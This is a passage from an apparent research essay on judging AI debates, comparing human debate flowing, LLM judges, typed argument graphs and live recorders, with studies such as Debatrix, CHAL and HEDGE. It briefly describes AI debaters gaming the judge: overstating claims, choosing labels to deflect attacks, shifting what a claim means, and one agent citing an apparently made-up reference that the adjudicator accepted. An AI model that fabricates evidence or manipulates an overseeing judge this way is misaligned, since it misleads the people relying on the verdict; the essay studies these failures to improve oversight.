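The dropped-argument convention follows from the first three. In ordinary conversation, people assume agreement unless somebody objects. If a statement looks acceptable and a side has a duty to object to anything it rejects, that side's silence amounts to consent. The judge does not raise objections herself, because under self-administration that is the debaters' job.

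Jacobs rejects the traditional maxim that whoever asserts something must prove it. Proofs consist of assertions, so a debater who had to prove every one could never finish. Most statements can stand until someone disputes them. If the judge treats leaving the program alone as the default, Alice has to argue that the patch is safe, but she doesn't have to prove that the test suite passes, since Bob accepts that it does.

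This account is attractive for AI debate because a judge who cannot assess an argument directly may still be able to see whether the other side answered it. But surviving an objection means little if the opponent was too weak to find the right one. Jacobs says that ideal debaters, with enough competence, motivation and time, would continue until they had nothing left to say, but real debaters run out of time first. Some exploit this by spreading, which means talking extremely fast to raise more objections than the other side can answer. One author complained in 1982 that the average judge could not follow 275 words a minute, and a 2011 documentary claimed to have recorded debaters at 500. At that speed, a gap on the flow may only mean that the judge missed something. An AI judge that reads the transcript at least avoids this problem.

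### From the flow to the ballot

After the last speech, the judge first decides whether the plan falls within the resolution, if the negative has disputed this. If the affirmative loses this issue, it loses the debate. Otherwise, the judge follows each issue, one at a time, across its row to the last entry, ignoring arguments made too late and noting which ones the speakers extended. As Snider describes it, the judge awards each issue to a team, decides how much force the issue has, and then weighs the issues against each other.

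Snider expresses the weighing as a formula. Let *S* be the size of the harm that the affirmative wants to prevent, *I* the share of it that existing policies will not prevent, *V* the share of the remainder that the plan would prevent, and *D* the harm that the plan would cause. The affirmative wins if

*S* × *I* × *V* > *D*.

In his example, the affirmative wants cars to have special bright rear lights. It shows that 10,000 people die each year in rear-end collisions, that existing measures fail to prevent 80% of these deaths, and that the lights would prevent half of those. The plan would save 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4,000 lives. The negative shows that drivers who feel safer would drive more recklessly, which would cause 5,000 deaths, so the negative wins.

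The formula also shows why a drop need not be fatal. Suppose the affirmative never answers the argument about reckless driving, so the judge has to accept all 5,000 deaths. If the affirmative has shown that the lights would prevent 70% of the remaining deaths instead of 50%, the plan saves 5,600 lives and the affirmative still wins.

Snider admits that real debates rarely supply such clean numbers. He advises debaters to use their rebuttals to compare the arguments by how large each effect is, how likely it is, how soon it would happen and how good the evidence is. If they don't, the judge has to make the comparison, which makes judge intervention (deciding on grounds the debaters did not put forward) more likely.

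The patch debate needs a little of this. In the top row, the judge accepts that the length can be false, so the length check counts for much less. In the bottom row, Alice has one successful run and Bob says that one is too few, but neither explains how much testing would be enough, so the judge has to supply a standard. Jacobs concedes that judges always use some judgement of this sort, and says they should do it as a reasonable person would. Bob probably wins, because Alice has only a disputed test and a check that a sender can get around.

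Suppose the 128 KB input Alice ran by hand carried a false length. Her test would then have answered A2 as well, but she never said so, and a judge who makes the connection for her is intervening. Alice had to apply the test to the top row herself. This rule lets the judge say exactly which words decided the debate, but the verdict may be wrong about the patch.

Jacobs quotes a critic who wrote in 1975 that many judges let themselves be "programmed by the flowsheet", and so rewarded obscure cases and large numbers of arguments. Snider warns debaters that some judges first decide who should win and then sort out the issues to match. Such a judge could keep a tidy flow and still decide on general impression. The flow is therefore useful evidence of how a judge decided only if the judge's stated reasons refer to particular entries on it.

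### Language models as judges

A language model can read a whole transcript at once and judge the debate without taking notes. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) uses such a judge. Google's Gemini read the transcripts of 20 simulated policy debates, in which an AI system argued against cases that people had written, and judged the system the winner of 17. Gemini often praised the system's line-by-line refutation, much as a human flow judge might, but a model can write such praise without having followed each argument from speech to speech.

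Earlier models, at least, had trouble with this. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Debatrix*, gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 22 debates from major university championships. In these debates four teams compete, two on each side, and two speak only in the second half. Over three runs, GPT-4 always chose one of those two teams. In 56 of 66 verdicts it chose the team that spoke last, which the human judges had picked least often. The researchers suggest that the last speaker looks convincing because nobody gets to reply.

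Debatrix has the model take notes on one speech at a time, analysing its arguments and evidence. The model reads each new speech together with its analyses of the earlier ones, then reaches a verdict from the analyses alone. It does this separately for the arguments, the sources, the language and the clash between teams, and combines the results. Using ChatGPT, then a weaker model than GPT-4, Debatrix named a winning team 51.5% of the time, against 34.9% for GPT-4, and spread its choices fairly evenly across the four teams.

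These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two teams won in 16 of the 22 debates and naming either one counted as correct. A random guess would have been right 43% of the time, and always naming the team that opened for the opposition would have been right 73% of the time. Note-taking without the separate passes scored only 30.3%, so the notes alone don't explain Debatrix's result. Debatrix also did slightly better than GPT-4 on 100 two-sided debates from a website, with an error of 42 against 45. Calling every debate a tie would have given an error of 48. These models are now long out of date, and the experiment is mainly useful as an early design. Debatrix gave each speech its own analysis, much like the columns of a flow, but it had no rows to match arguments with their replies, so an unanswered argument left no gap for the model to notice.

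*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* gives its AI judges instructions for handling dropped arguments, which are those the other side didn't answer. The judge must first quote both sides of each major disagreement, say who won it and justify the decision in at least two sentences. It must then list the dropped arguments, assess the strength of each "as if it had not been dropped", and only then consider whether the failure to answer seriously weakens the other side. The judge must comment on every speech and may not introduce arguments or evidence of its own.

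This rule is weaker than the one in policy debate. A policy judge would accept A2 and ask how much it matters, whereas a judge with these instructions could decide that A2 was a poor argument and give it little credit. The debaters, however, were told that "dropped arguments are considered conceded" and that late replies to early arguments would count for less. A debater who relied on this might spend its final speech pointing out that its opponent had dropped an argument, even though the judge might give that little weight.

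Six judges, two copies each of three models, decided 60 debates under these instructions. They were unanimous in only 23 (38.3%), and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%, although the researchers had tried to make the topics balanced. The researchers had no human verdicts on these debates for comparison, so they did not use the AI verdicts for their main findings. Detailed instructions to track arguments were not enough to make these models agree, but the judges may have disagreed because they tracked the arguments differently or because they weighed them differently.

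Separating the two requires debates in which somebody already knows which arguments went unanswered. The GitHub user shippy tries to create such debates in *DebateFlow*, a benchmark for AI judges. Two language models debate in four speeches, in the same order as Alice and Bob. The program can instruct one side to drop arguments, use weak evidence, leave gaps in its logic or fail to meet its burden of proof. The AI judge then predicts the winner and scores both sides on how well they engaged with each other, met their burdens, rebutted specific points, developed their arguments across speeches and adapted to what the opponent said.

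The planted flaw is known in advance, so one can check whether the judge noticed it. But a model told to drop an argument might still answer it, so someone has to confirm that each flaw is there. The project includes software that lets people read and score the debates. As of February 2026, shippy had posted the code and 12 starting topics, but no results.

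## The case for debaters who label their own claims

A debater who begins a reply with "on their first argument" has already identified which argument the reply addresses, which is the hardest part of extraction. Typed claim nodes make this a requirement. Debaters enter each argument in the graph, label it, and state which claim it supports or attacks, then argue for it in ordinary prose underneath.

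The main advantage of having debaters label their own claims is that they know what they meant. An extractor has to infer that Bob's remark about the sender answers Alice's point about the length check, and extractors do worst at this kind of inference. Bob may be wrong to think that his remark defeats Alice's point, but he knows which point he was trying to answer.

The prose matters too. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater can keep changing what a very short claim means. If each claim has text under it, the debater has room to explain the claim, and the opponent can hold the debater to that explanation.

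### What goes into a node

Bob might enter A2 like this:

```
Identifier   A2
Label        Objection
Claim        The sender supplies the length that the patch checks,
             so it can be false.
Prose body   The patch compares the length that the sender declares
             with the space available. It never counts the bytes that
             arrive. A sender could declare 1 KB and send 128 KB, and
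             the program would copy all of it into a space that is too
             small. I have not tested this.
Links        Attacks S1
```

The identifier lets Alice answer A2 by name in any later speech. The label shows the judge what kind of point it is, and in some systems it also determines how an opponent may attack it. Only the one-sentence claim appears in the graph, so a judge can see the whole debate at a glance and open the bodies of the nodes that matter. In the body of his node, Bob explains how a false length could cause a crash, which his original speech did not do, and clarifies which length he thinks Alice's patch checks.

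Links can also have labels. ASPIC+, a formal theory of argument, distinguishes three kinds of attack: undermining an argument's premise, rebutting its conclusion, and undercutting the step from premise to conclusion. The simple graph could show A1 only as an attack on S2, but with labeled links Bob could enter it as an undercutting attack on the step from S2 to R.

### From planning meetings to Kialo

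The idea of sorting a discussion into labelled parts comes from planning. *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) proposed issue-based information systems, or IBIS, to help groups work through political decisions. Participants raise issues, take positions on them, and give arguments about those positions. The abstract, which appears on the CogNexus Institute's page *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, also lists topics, questions of fact and model problems as elements. Government agencies were already trying three hand-operated versions.

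In the patch debate, the issue would be whether to merge the patch, and Alice and Bob would hold opposite positions on it. Whether the sender supplies the length would be labeled a question of fact, which is useful to a judge because somebody can settle it by reading the code. In the late 1980s, Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman put a version of the scheme on screen in a program called gIBIS, with links that showed whether an argument supported or opposed a position.

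The debate website Kialo uses far fewer labels. According to the *Kialo Guide*, a discussion has a thesis at the top and a tree of claims beneath it, each a pro or a con. The site relies on its users to keep the tree in order. On Kialo Edu, its version for schools, they can flag a claim as a duplicate, as more than one claim, or as unrelated if it neither supports nor refutes the claim above it. A2 might well be flagged as more than one claim, because it states both that the sender supplies the length and that the length can be false. While a user is writing, the site also lists the existing claims with the most similar wording. The user can then link an existing claim in a second place instead of writing it again, according to Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims*.

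A system that lets authors place their own claims can still have other people check the placement. In MIT's Deliberatorium, for example, moderators certify a post once it is in the right place.

### The evidence card

American policy debaters have for decades put a short claim above a long text. They do this on evidence cards, named for the actual cards onto which debaters once glued passages cut from magazines. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) collects millions of these cards from an online archive where teams share evidence. A card starts with a tag, a short statement of what the evidence is supposed to show. Below it are a full citation and a quotation, often several pages long. The debater underlines or bolds the crucial parts of the quotation and highlights the words to read aloud. Two more headings, used for filing, give the speech the card belongs in and the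 broad argument it supports.

One card in the collection has the tag "Capitalist accumulation is unsustainable, causes extinction and planetary immiseration" above a quotation from a 2023 journal article by the sociologist William Robinson. If Bob made a card for A2, the tag would be his one-sentence claim, the citation would give the file and line number, and the quotation would be the code, with the line that reads the sender's length highlighted. Alice could then check his claim without having to trust him.

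The format works at scale. The collection covers debates from 2014 to 2022 and has about 3.5 million full-text documents. Removing near-duplicates reduces its 4.8 million entries to about 756,000, which suggests that debaters reuse cards heavily. They can do this because a card makes sense outside its original speech.

Roush and colleagues also trained language models to write tags from the quoted text. The best model, a version of Meta's LLaMA3-70B, scored 37.2% on a measure of how many words its tags shared with the debaters' own. It scored 54.6% on the same measure when summarising US legislation. The tasks differ in other ways, such as summary length, but the score for tags may be lower partly because a tag depends on what the debater wants to prove. An extractor given only the text has to infer that.

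Roush also led the team that built DeepDebater, the AI system whose simulated policy debates Gemini judged. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* explains that DeepDebater's agents must be able to trace every substantive claim to a card. They search a database of more than three million cards, often go through hundreds for a single argument, and have a reviewing agent criticise the result. Five experienced debate coaches compared three of the system's arguments with three that people had written on the same topic, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how accurately the tags summarised the evidence, the system scored 4.81 and people scored 4.05. Six arguments are a small sample, even though the researchers repeated the comparison three times. Still, AI debaters that have a reason to write faithful tags seem able to do so at least as well as human debaters.

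### Labels that determine the attack

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Tommaso Giovannelli and Griffin Kent use many more labels. Their system, CHAL, is for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each AI agent argues from an assigned outlook, and keeps its whole position as a graph of typed nodes:

| Label | What the agent enters | Some of the attacks it invites |
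|---|---|---|
| Definition | A term and its meaning | It is too broad, too narrow or circular, or it presupposes the conclusion |
| Assumption | A premise, marked as foundational, empirical, methodological or scoping | It has the wrong type, or nothing supports it |
| Evidence | A finding or argument and its source | It is unreliable, irrelevant or insufficient |
| Claim | A conclusion, the nodes it depends on, the steps between them and a testable prediction | A counterexample refutes it, or one of the steps does not follow |
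| Counterposition | The agent's best objection to its own view, with a reply and a rating of that reply | The reply is only partial |
| Uncertainty | An open question and its importance | The agent should answer it |

These nodes contain less free prose than a card. For example, a claim's reasoning goes into a list of at least three steps: the premises, exactly one inference, and a conclusion that must match the claim.

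In each round, every agent challenges particular nodes in the other agents' graphs and picks its line of attack from a list of 27. The defender must refute the challenge, concede it or defer. An adjudicator, which does not know the agents' assigned outlooks, scores the challenge and the rebuttal from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, then combines each side's two scores using weights the user sets. A side wins the exchange if its combined score is ahead by a set margin (0.15 was enough in the published examples). Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

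The verdict changes the graph. If the challenge wins, the defender must weaken the node and add the objection to its own list of counterpositions. The defender may not immediately rate its reply to the objection as sufficient. If the rebuttal wins, the node's strength rises by 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.15 above its starting value. An agent cannot raise an existing node's strength just because it feels more confident.

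A formula then gives the strength of the agent's overall thesis. If the agent has *n* claims with an average strength of *s̄*, the thesis has a strength of

*s̄* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

under the default settings. Suppose Alice's thesis is that the patch is safe, and she gives S1 and S2 a strength of 0.8 each. The thesis then has a strength of 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. If Bob's challenge forces her to lower S1 to 0.4, the average falls to 0.6 and the thesis to 0.4. She would end up at 0.4 as well if she withdrew S1 altogether. The formula rewards breadth, so it also gives agents a reason to split one claim into two.

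Another, more questionable rule is that no node may be stronger than the weakest node it depends on. This is right for a chain of reasoning, which fails if any step fails, but wrong for independent reasons. Suppose Alice bases S2 on the test results, with strength 0.9, and then adds her one manual run, with strength 0.4. S2 can now be no stronger than 0.4, so Alice would do better to leave out the manual run. Snider's advice to number independent reasons and letter the steps of a chain would avoid this, but CHAL has no label for the difference.

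### What the free-will debates showed

Giovannelli and Kent had two agents, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist, hold five-round debates on free will, ten under each of three adjudicators. All the agents and adjudicators used OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini. The agent with the better average result across all the exchanges won the debate. When the adjudicator scored only logic, the Empiricist won eight of the ten debates, and it won all ten when logic and ethics counted equally. When the adjudicator scored only ethics, by Kantian standards, the Supernaturalist won nine. The share of unresolved exchanges rose from 7.8% under logic alone to 73.2% under ethics alone, because most of the disputes had no ethical content.

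The agents began from the same graphs each time, so the adjudicator's standard largely determined who won. The labels made it easier to see how. In one exchange under the equal weighting, the Supernaturalist objected that brain signals which predict a decision need not cause it. The Empiricist cited an evidence node about experiments in which stimulating the brain changed people's decisions. The adjudicator accepted that this answered the objection but still ruled for the Supernaturalist, reasoning that denying free will undermines human autonomy. An auditor who disagrees can find the exchange and the nodes involved.

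These experiments compare CHAL with itself under different settings. None has the same agents debate in plain prose, so they do not show that the labels improved the agents' arguments or the adjudicator's judgement.

An evidence label also guarantees much less than a card does. Two of the Empiricist's evidence nodes cite "Doe et al.", one from 2020 and one from 2024, which looks very much like a made-up reference. When the Supernaturalist questioned the 2024 study, the Empiricist described its statistical methods, and the adjudicator gave this defence 0.8 for logic. No stage involves looking up a source. If the node had been required to include a quotation and a working citation, as a card is, the opponent could have checked the source.

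### Claims that overstate their bodies

A debater who writes both the claim and the body can make the claim stronger than the body supports. Bob might enter "Any sender can crash the program" above a body that ends with "I have not tested this." A judge who reads only the graph will give him more credit than he deserves. Policy debate has the same problem. Roush and colleagues call tags "biased" summaries, and note that debaters often write the tag first and then look for evidence that fits it.

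This kind of error is easier to catch than a wrong guess by an extractor, because the two texts to compare are in the same node. In the patch debate, a checker would have 13 questions to answer, one for each of the seven claims and their bodies and one for each of the six declared links, while an extractor that tests every pair of units in both directions would have 42. Debaters and coaches already judge cards on whether the quotation supports the tag. To capture such judgements, Roush and colleagues had a language model rate 85,600 cards on 25 points, including the strength of the warrant, though they warn that they have not validated the ratings against experts on a large scale.

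*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds a check of this kind into a debate. Its agents argue about how to classify names in a sentence, for instance whether "Amazon" refers to an organisation or a person. Each agent fills in fields adapted from Stephen Toulmin's model of argument: a claim, its ground (the evidence in the sentence), a warrant, further backing and a possible rebuttal. A separate model then scores how well the sentence and the category definitions support the argument, and only the two best-supported candidates go on to the debate. Opponents may attack only the ground and the warrant. A debater can rewrite a part that attacks have weakened too much, but each rewrite lowers that part's credibility.

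The system beat the strongest earlier methods by 11.37 points on average at finding and classifying names. It differs from them in other ways, such as skipping the debate for easy sentences, so the gain may not come from the fields. The check is also easier there than in most debates, because all the evidence is in one sentence. In the patch debate, a checker could confirm that Bob's body supports his claim without knowing whether the body is true.

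A judge can also discourage overstatement by holding debaters to the claim as they wrote it. In one of the free-will debates, the Supernaturalist claimed that moral responsibility in human societies implies free will. The Empiricist answered that people hold corporations responsible without thinking they have free will. The Supernaturalist replied that it meant only the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve blame. The adjudicator scored the challenge at 0.9 and the defence at 0.4 because the node did not contain this restriction, though the Supernaturalist could still narrow the claim afterwards. This scoring is strict, and a sympathetic reader of prose might have understood the narrower meaning from the start. If the claim had come with a prose body, the debater could have stated the restriction there, but the judge would then need a rule about which text counts when the two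 differ.

### Labels chosen to deflect an attack

Debaters can also choose a label because it is hard to attack. Suppose Alice labels "Senders report the correct length" as a scoping assumption, which sets the limits of the question. Bob's objection that senders can lie then looks like changing the subject. If she had labelled the sentence as an empirical assumption, he could have asked for her evidence.

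Something like this happened in a sample graph that Giovannelli and Kent published. The agent assumed that everything real is physical. It answered the objection that minds might have non-physical aspects by saying that physicalism was a scoping assumption, so such aspects fell outside the inquiry, and it rated this reply as sufficient. The agent revised the node after a later objection that an assumption of this type did not deserve the maximum strength without empirical support.

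The main remedy is to let opponents challenge labels as well as claims. CHAL's list of attacks includes asking whether an assumption has the right type. In the patch debate, Bob could argue that the patch's safety depends on whether senders tell the truth, which is a factual matter. If the judge agreed, she could relabel Alice's node. But arguing about the label would leave Bob less of his speech for arguing about the patch.

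Debaters can also mislabel by accident. The same sample graph records 21 objections, and 11 of them name a line of attack that is not on CHAL's list. Three more use "over-extension", which is meant for definitions that are too broad, against an assumption. The agents had little to gain from these errors. If labels decide which attacks a debater may make, such errors could rule out a good objection, so treating labels as information for the judge would be safer. A smaller set of labels would also help. A Kialo user can hardly confuse a pro with a con, although the label "pro" gives little guidance on how to test a claim.

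### The burden of formal entry

The oldest objection is that people think badly when software makes them classify their thoughts. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall draw on years of building and using interactive systems, and they trace many of the difficulties to users who were unwilling or unable to make structure explicit. Some users rejected the formal parts of a system, and others worked around them. Someone still working out an argument may not know whether a sentence is an assumption or a conclusion, and having to decide too early can commit them to a distinction that turns out to be wrong.

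AI debaters don't get tired of labeling their claims, but requiring labels still has drawbacks. CHAL rejects nodes that break its format and makes the agent try again, and Giovannelli and Kent expect smaller models to struggle with the format. One debate between two agents cost about $2. The graphs also grow quickly. The Supernaturalist's graph grew from 21 nodes to about 56 over five rounds with the adjudicator that scored only logic, and 19 of the final nodes were objections to its own position. A human judge would have trouble reading two graphs of that size. It is unknown whether the format also makes a model's arguments worse, because every agent in the experiments had to use it.

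*Formality Considered Harmful* is about people, but one solution to the problem it describes would also suit AI debaters. *Balancing Formality with Informality*, a short paper on managing knowledge in organisations, recommends adding structure in stages, and only to knowledge that is already stable. Bob could write his speech as ordinary prose, then divide it into labelled nodes once he knows what he has argued. He would be doing an extractor's work, but unlike a separate extractor, he would know what he meant.

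CHAL's agents work in the opposite order, entering definitions, assumptions and evidence first and writing the thesis last. This is supposed to stop them from inventing reasons for a conclusion they have already chosen. The precaution is sensible for an agent that is trying to form a view, but Alice and Bob each already have an answer to defend, so they would lose little by writing the prose first.

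## The case for a recorder who keeps the graph during the debate

A recorder takes over the dividing and labelling while the debaters are still there to correct mistakes. If the recorder attaches Bob's remark about the sender to the wrong claim, Bob can point out the error in one sentence. An extractor working from the finished transcript can't get such corrections from the debaters.

A live graph can also improve what the debaters say next. If A2 had been marked as unanswered during the debate, Alice would probably have replied to it, and the judge could have weighed her best answer. The graph can show the two sides where they disagree, so they don't waste a speech on points they both accept.

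### Dialogue mapping

People have kept graphs of discussions during meetings for decades. Jeff Conklin, who helped build gIBIS, developed a group practice he named dialogue mapping. A facilitator listens to the discussion and draws it on a shared screen as questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. After adding a point, the facilitator checks the wording with the speaker and changes it if necessary. When somebody repeats a point, the facilitator can point to it on the map.

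Software can now do part of this job. *MeetMap* (2025) tested two ways of dividing the work between people and a language model, with ten pairs of users in online meetings. In the first, the model summarised the conversation into nodes and people drew the links. In the second, the model drew small maps and people corrected them. Users preferred the system to ordinary note-taking. They liked the first version because drawing the links helped them make sense of the discussion, and the second because it took little effort. These preferences don't show whether the maps were accurate.

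Other programs use the structure to steer the conversation. The agent in *A Contribution to COVID-19 Prevention through Crowd Collaboration using Conversational AI* (2021) sorts sentences from an online discussion into issues, ideas, pros and cons, links them, and uses 200 rules to decide which prompts to post. According to *Guided Sensemaking*, a similar agent by Ito and colleagues led to more comprehensive discussions and more satisfied users. *Guided Sensemaking* proposes showing participants a graph of their own draft so they can revise the text before it joins the shared graph. In a debate, a useful rule would be to remind each side of its unanswered objections just before it speaks.

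### Debating the first disagreement

Localized Multi-Agent Debate, the system by Gao and colleagues, lets the record decide what the agents discuss next. Three copies of a model answer a question that takes several steps of reasoning, as follows:

1. Each copy writes a solution in ordinary prose and gives an answer. If the answers agree, the process stops.
2. An extractor turns each solution into an ordered list of single claims. It keeps the answer separate, so that it cannot change the answer by accident.
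3. A localizer reads the lists from the beginning and marks the claim in each where the first conflict appears.
4. The copies debate that conflict for one round. Each sees the rival claims and its own reasoning up to that point.
5. A resolver writes a replacement claim and quotes evidence for it.
6. A commit guard admits the replacement if it keeps to the subject and relation in the question, and if every quotation appears word for word in the source text. The copies then write new solutions that build on the admitted claim. If the guard rejects it, they vote on the answer instead.

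One question asked for the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. All three copies correctly traced the line from the earl to his father and then to his grandfather, Sir Arthur Gore, 2nd Baronet. Two of them then continued to an earlier ancestor and answered with the 1st Baronet, so a vote would have chosen the wrong man. The localizer found that the solutions differed only in their last step, and after one round both copies changed their answer to the 2nd Baronet.

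Gao and colleagues tested ten models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of multi-step questions. They compared the system with a single solution, a vote among three solutions, two kinds of debate over whole solutions, and a debate between assigned sides. The system had the best average accuracy for every model, beating the strongest alternative by 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points. It beat every alternative with all ten models on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four steps, so an early mistake can affect more later steps.

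They did not test the system with the extractor removed or made worse. Ordinary debate lacks the extractor, the guard and the fresh solutions after each correction, so the gain could come from any of these. They did test the guard. On questions where it had rejected at least one replacement, the system scored 56.0% with the guard and 48.4% when it admitted every replacement, so bad entries in a running record evidently lower the score.

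### Choosing what to keep

HEDGE (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) keeps a shared graph during a longer discussion. In the main tests, two agents propose answers and a third criticises them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, splits each reply into single claims. A trained selector then decides whether to store each claim, hold it as a backup or omit it.

The program groups stored claims by subject, and one claim can belong to several groups. GPT-4o-mini labels each link within a group by whether one claim supports, refutes, gives evidence for, depends on or leads to another. An agent preparing a reply receives up to eight claims from each of the three most relevant groups, with the links between them. After each round, the program re-evaluates the backups, merges similar groups and removes groups that have had little to do with the discussion for three rounds.

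Abaskohi and colleagues trained the selector on simulated debates. They first labelled each claim by whether agents later reused it, needed it to resolve a conflict or relied on it for the final answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and useful storage and penalised a large memory.

With agents running on GPT-4o-mini, HEDGE beat the strongest rival memory system by an average of 5.0 points across seven benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics to whole novels. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was on questions with two contradictory passages. HEDGE also needed about a third fewer rounds and half as much memory. However, some of the scores look too low. Abaskohi and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, solved only 57.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems by itself. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026)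 reports 77.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from the same collection. The prompts or the grading may have lowered the scores, possibly more for some methods than for others.

Selecting which claims to store clearly helped, since accuracy on the contradictory passages fell from 57.8% to 51.7% when the system stored every claim. Changing the model that labels the links changed scores by at most 0.5 points on any benchmark. Either all four models tested label links well enough or the links hardly matter, and only testing a version without links could show which. Grouping mattered more than the choice of labeling model. Claims normally must share key words as well as a general meaning to join the same group, and dropping the key-word rule lowered scores by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

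### Showing both sides of a contradiction

A recorder that finds two conflicting claims can pick the likelier one or show both. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices using three agents that answered questions about long conversations. The agents' memory held simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, including planted false facts that contradicted true ones. When the memory passed on only its top-ranked fact, the answers had an F1 score of 0.116, based on the words they shared with the correct answers. When it passed on both facts and their origins, the score was 0.456, and planted facts succeeded in 7 of 122 cases instead of 22.

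The test's design explains part of the gain. The memory ranked newer facts higher, and the researchers had given the planted facts later dates. A recorder that ranked claims more sensibly would lose less by choosing among them. But in a debate, choosing is the judge's job, so the recorder has little reason to do it first.

Khan and colleagues also came close to testing a recorder without the extraction. On another set of questions, agents given facts from the graph scored 0.154, while those given passages of the original dialogue scored 0.304. Agents with the whole conversation scored 0.503, at about 13 times the cost of the graph. When the graph version searched more widely, it found 76% of the relevant evidence instead of 30%, but its score stayed at 0.155. These graphs held facts without support or attack links, so the result may not fully apply to arguments, but it is still a good reason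 to show debaters the original words next to each node.

### How an early error spreads

If an extractor misplaces A2 after the last speech, somebody can run a better extractor on the same transcript. A live recorder's mistake is harder to undo because the debaters respond to it. Suppose the recorder files A2 as another complaint about the tests. Alice's 128 KB run then seems to answer both objections, and nobody appears to have challenged the length check. Bob must spend part of his closing speech correcting the graph. A better extractor could later put A2 in the right place but could not recover what Alice would have said about the length.

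AI agents are easily misled by what they read in earlier rounds. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) illustrates this with two agents who share a wrong answer and persuade a third to give up the right one. Tian and colleagues model the effect with a simple formula. If an agent reads *N* wrong answers from the previous round, its chance of being right in the next is

*e*^(−α*N*),

where α measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. If α is 0.5, the chance is 61% after one wrong answer and 37% after two. The formula is too generous in one respect, since it makes an agent that reads no wrong answers certain to be right.

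In one set of experiments, a mathematics model scored 82.0% when it voted among independent solutions but only 71.2% when three copies debated. Showing only the solution the model was most confident in raised the debate score to 80.2%. The same method lowered a stronger model's score from 79.2% to 75.0%, so filtering the record does not reliably improve scores.

The commit guard in Localized Multi-Agent Debate is a stricter filter, but a wrong conclusion can still come with a genuine quotation. In the Arran example, the source text says that the 2nd Baronet was the son of Paul Gore, "himself son of Sir Arthur Gore, 1st Baronet". A replacement that wrongly named the 1st Baronet as the earl's grandfather could have quoted those words and kept to the question's subject and relation. Once the guard admits a claim, later rounds don't reopen it. The system falls back on a vote only if the guard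 rejects a replacement or the rounds run out.

HEDGE can store a claim and its refutation side by side, and it keeps doubtful claims as backups for up to two rounds. Anything it omits stays out of the shared memory unless an agent raises it again. Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge that the selector may discard claims that would have been useful later, and that a false claim in memory may create a false consensus. In the extraction prompt, they also tell the model to remove opinions and signs of uncertainty. If Bob had added "I have not tested this" to A2, the model would probably have left it out of the graph, making him sound surer than he was.

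Checking new claims against the graph can make results worse. Khan and colleagues tried a gate that scored each new fact partly by how well it fitted what the memory already held. The gate rejected only 3 of the 122 planted facts, because the planted facts used familiar names and so fitted well. It also marked older facts as out of date when new ones contradicted them, even when the older facts were true, and the F1 score fell by 0.075.

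Checking the graph against the speakers' words is safer. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024), in *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, propose an interface for correcting a map after a meeting. It shows each argument with the part of the transcript it was drawn from, lets a person approve, reject, edit or move the argument, and logs every change. They had not yet evaluated the design. A log would be even more useful in a live debate, because an auditor could see exactly what Alice had in front of her when she failed to answer A2, and whether the recorder was to blame.

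### When the debaters are opponents

The agents in both systems are trying to find the right answer together, and none of these experiments tests a recorder in a debate between opponents. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, debate between assigned sides came last with every model, and one model scored 39.8% on yes-or-no questions in that format, worse than guessing. These results show that findings from cooperative agents may carry over poorly to opponents, but they don't show that a recorder would fail, because the debate had no recorder and the same model served as debaters and judge.

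Opponents have no shared answer, so a recorder should mark a claim as settled only when both sides accept it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a debater prompt with an instruction to state the opponent's strongest correct point. The recorder could enter that point as a concession.

Steering towards the first disagreement also becomes risky when debaters compete, because the localizer picks the earliest conflict whether or not it affects the answer. Cooperative agents have little reason to dispute a harmless step, but a debater with a weak case could do so to keep the discussion away from the step that would lose the debate. It would be safer to let each side name the disagreement it considers decisive and have the judge choose which to take up first.

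HEDGE's selector would need different training to record a debate. It learned to omit claims that nobody reused, but an objection may go unused because the other side has no answer to it. If Alice ignored A2 and Bob forgot to extend it, the selector might drop the best argument. The recorder should keep every objection until the judge has ruled.

A debater who wants to win might also use a correction to the record to add a new argument. On seeing A2 on the screen, Alice might explain that by "the length" she had always meant the number of bytes that actually arrive. That could be an honest clarification or a new argument made outside her speaking time. The recorder could accept corrections that her earlier words support and make her save anything else for her next speech, where Bob can answer it.

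## Where errors enter, and how large they are

Turning a debate into a graph can introduce errors at five steps: dividing the text, filling in what a speaker left unsaid, linking the claims, labelling the links, and merging repeated points. Researchers usually measure these errors by comparing a model's output on a finished text with the work of trained annotators. The results are also relevant to an automatic recorder, which does the same job with less of the debate available.

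The fullest measurements on dialogue come from Bhargava and colleagues. They tested models on 168 excerpts from the *Question Time* collection, 152 Reddit conversations about the 2016 US presidential debates, and 79 conversations from a game whose players solve a mystery together. All of these are short, averaging between 220 and 410 tokens (words or parts of words). The model that did best overall was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. It read five worked examples from *Question Time* and then produced each graph in a single step, with these results:

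| Collection | Precision, units | Recall, units | Precision, links | Recall, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Question Time* | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Reddit | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mystery game | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

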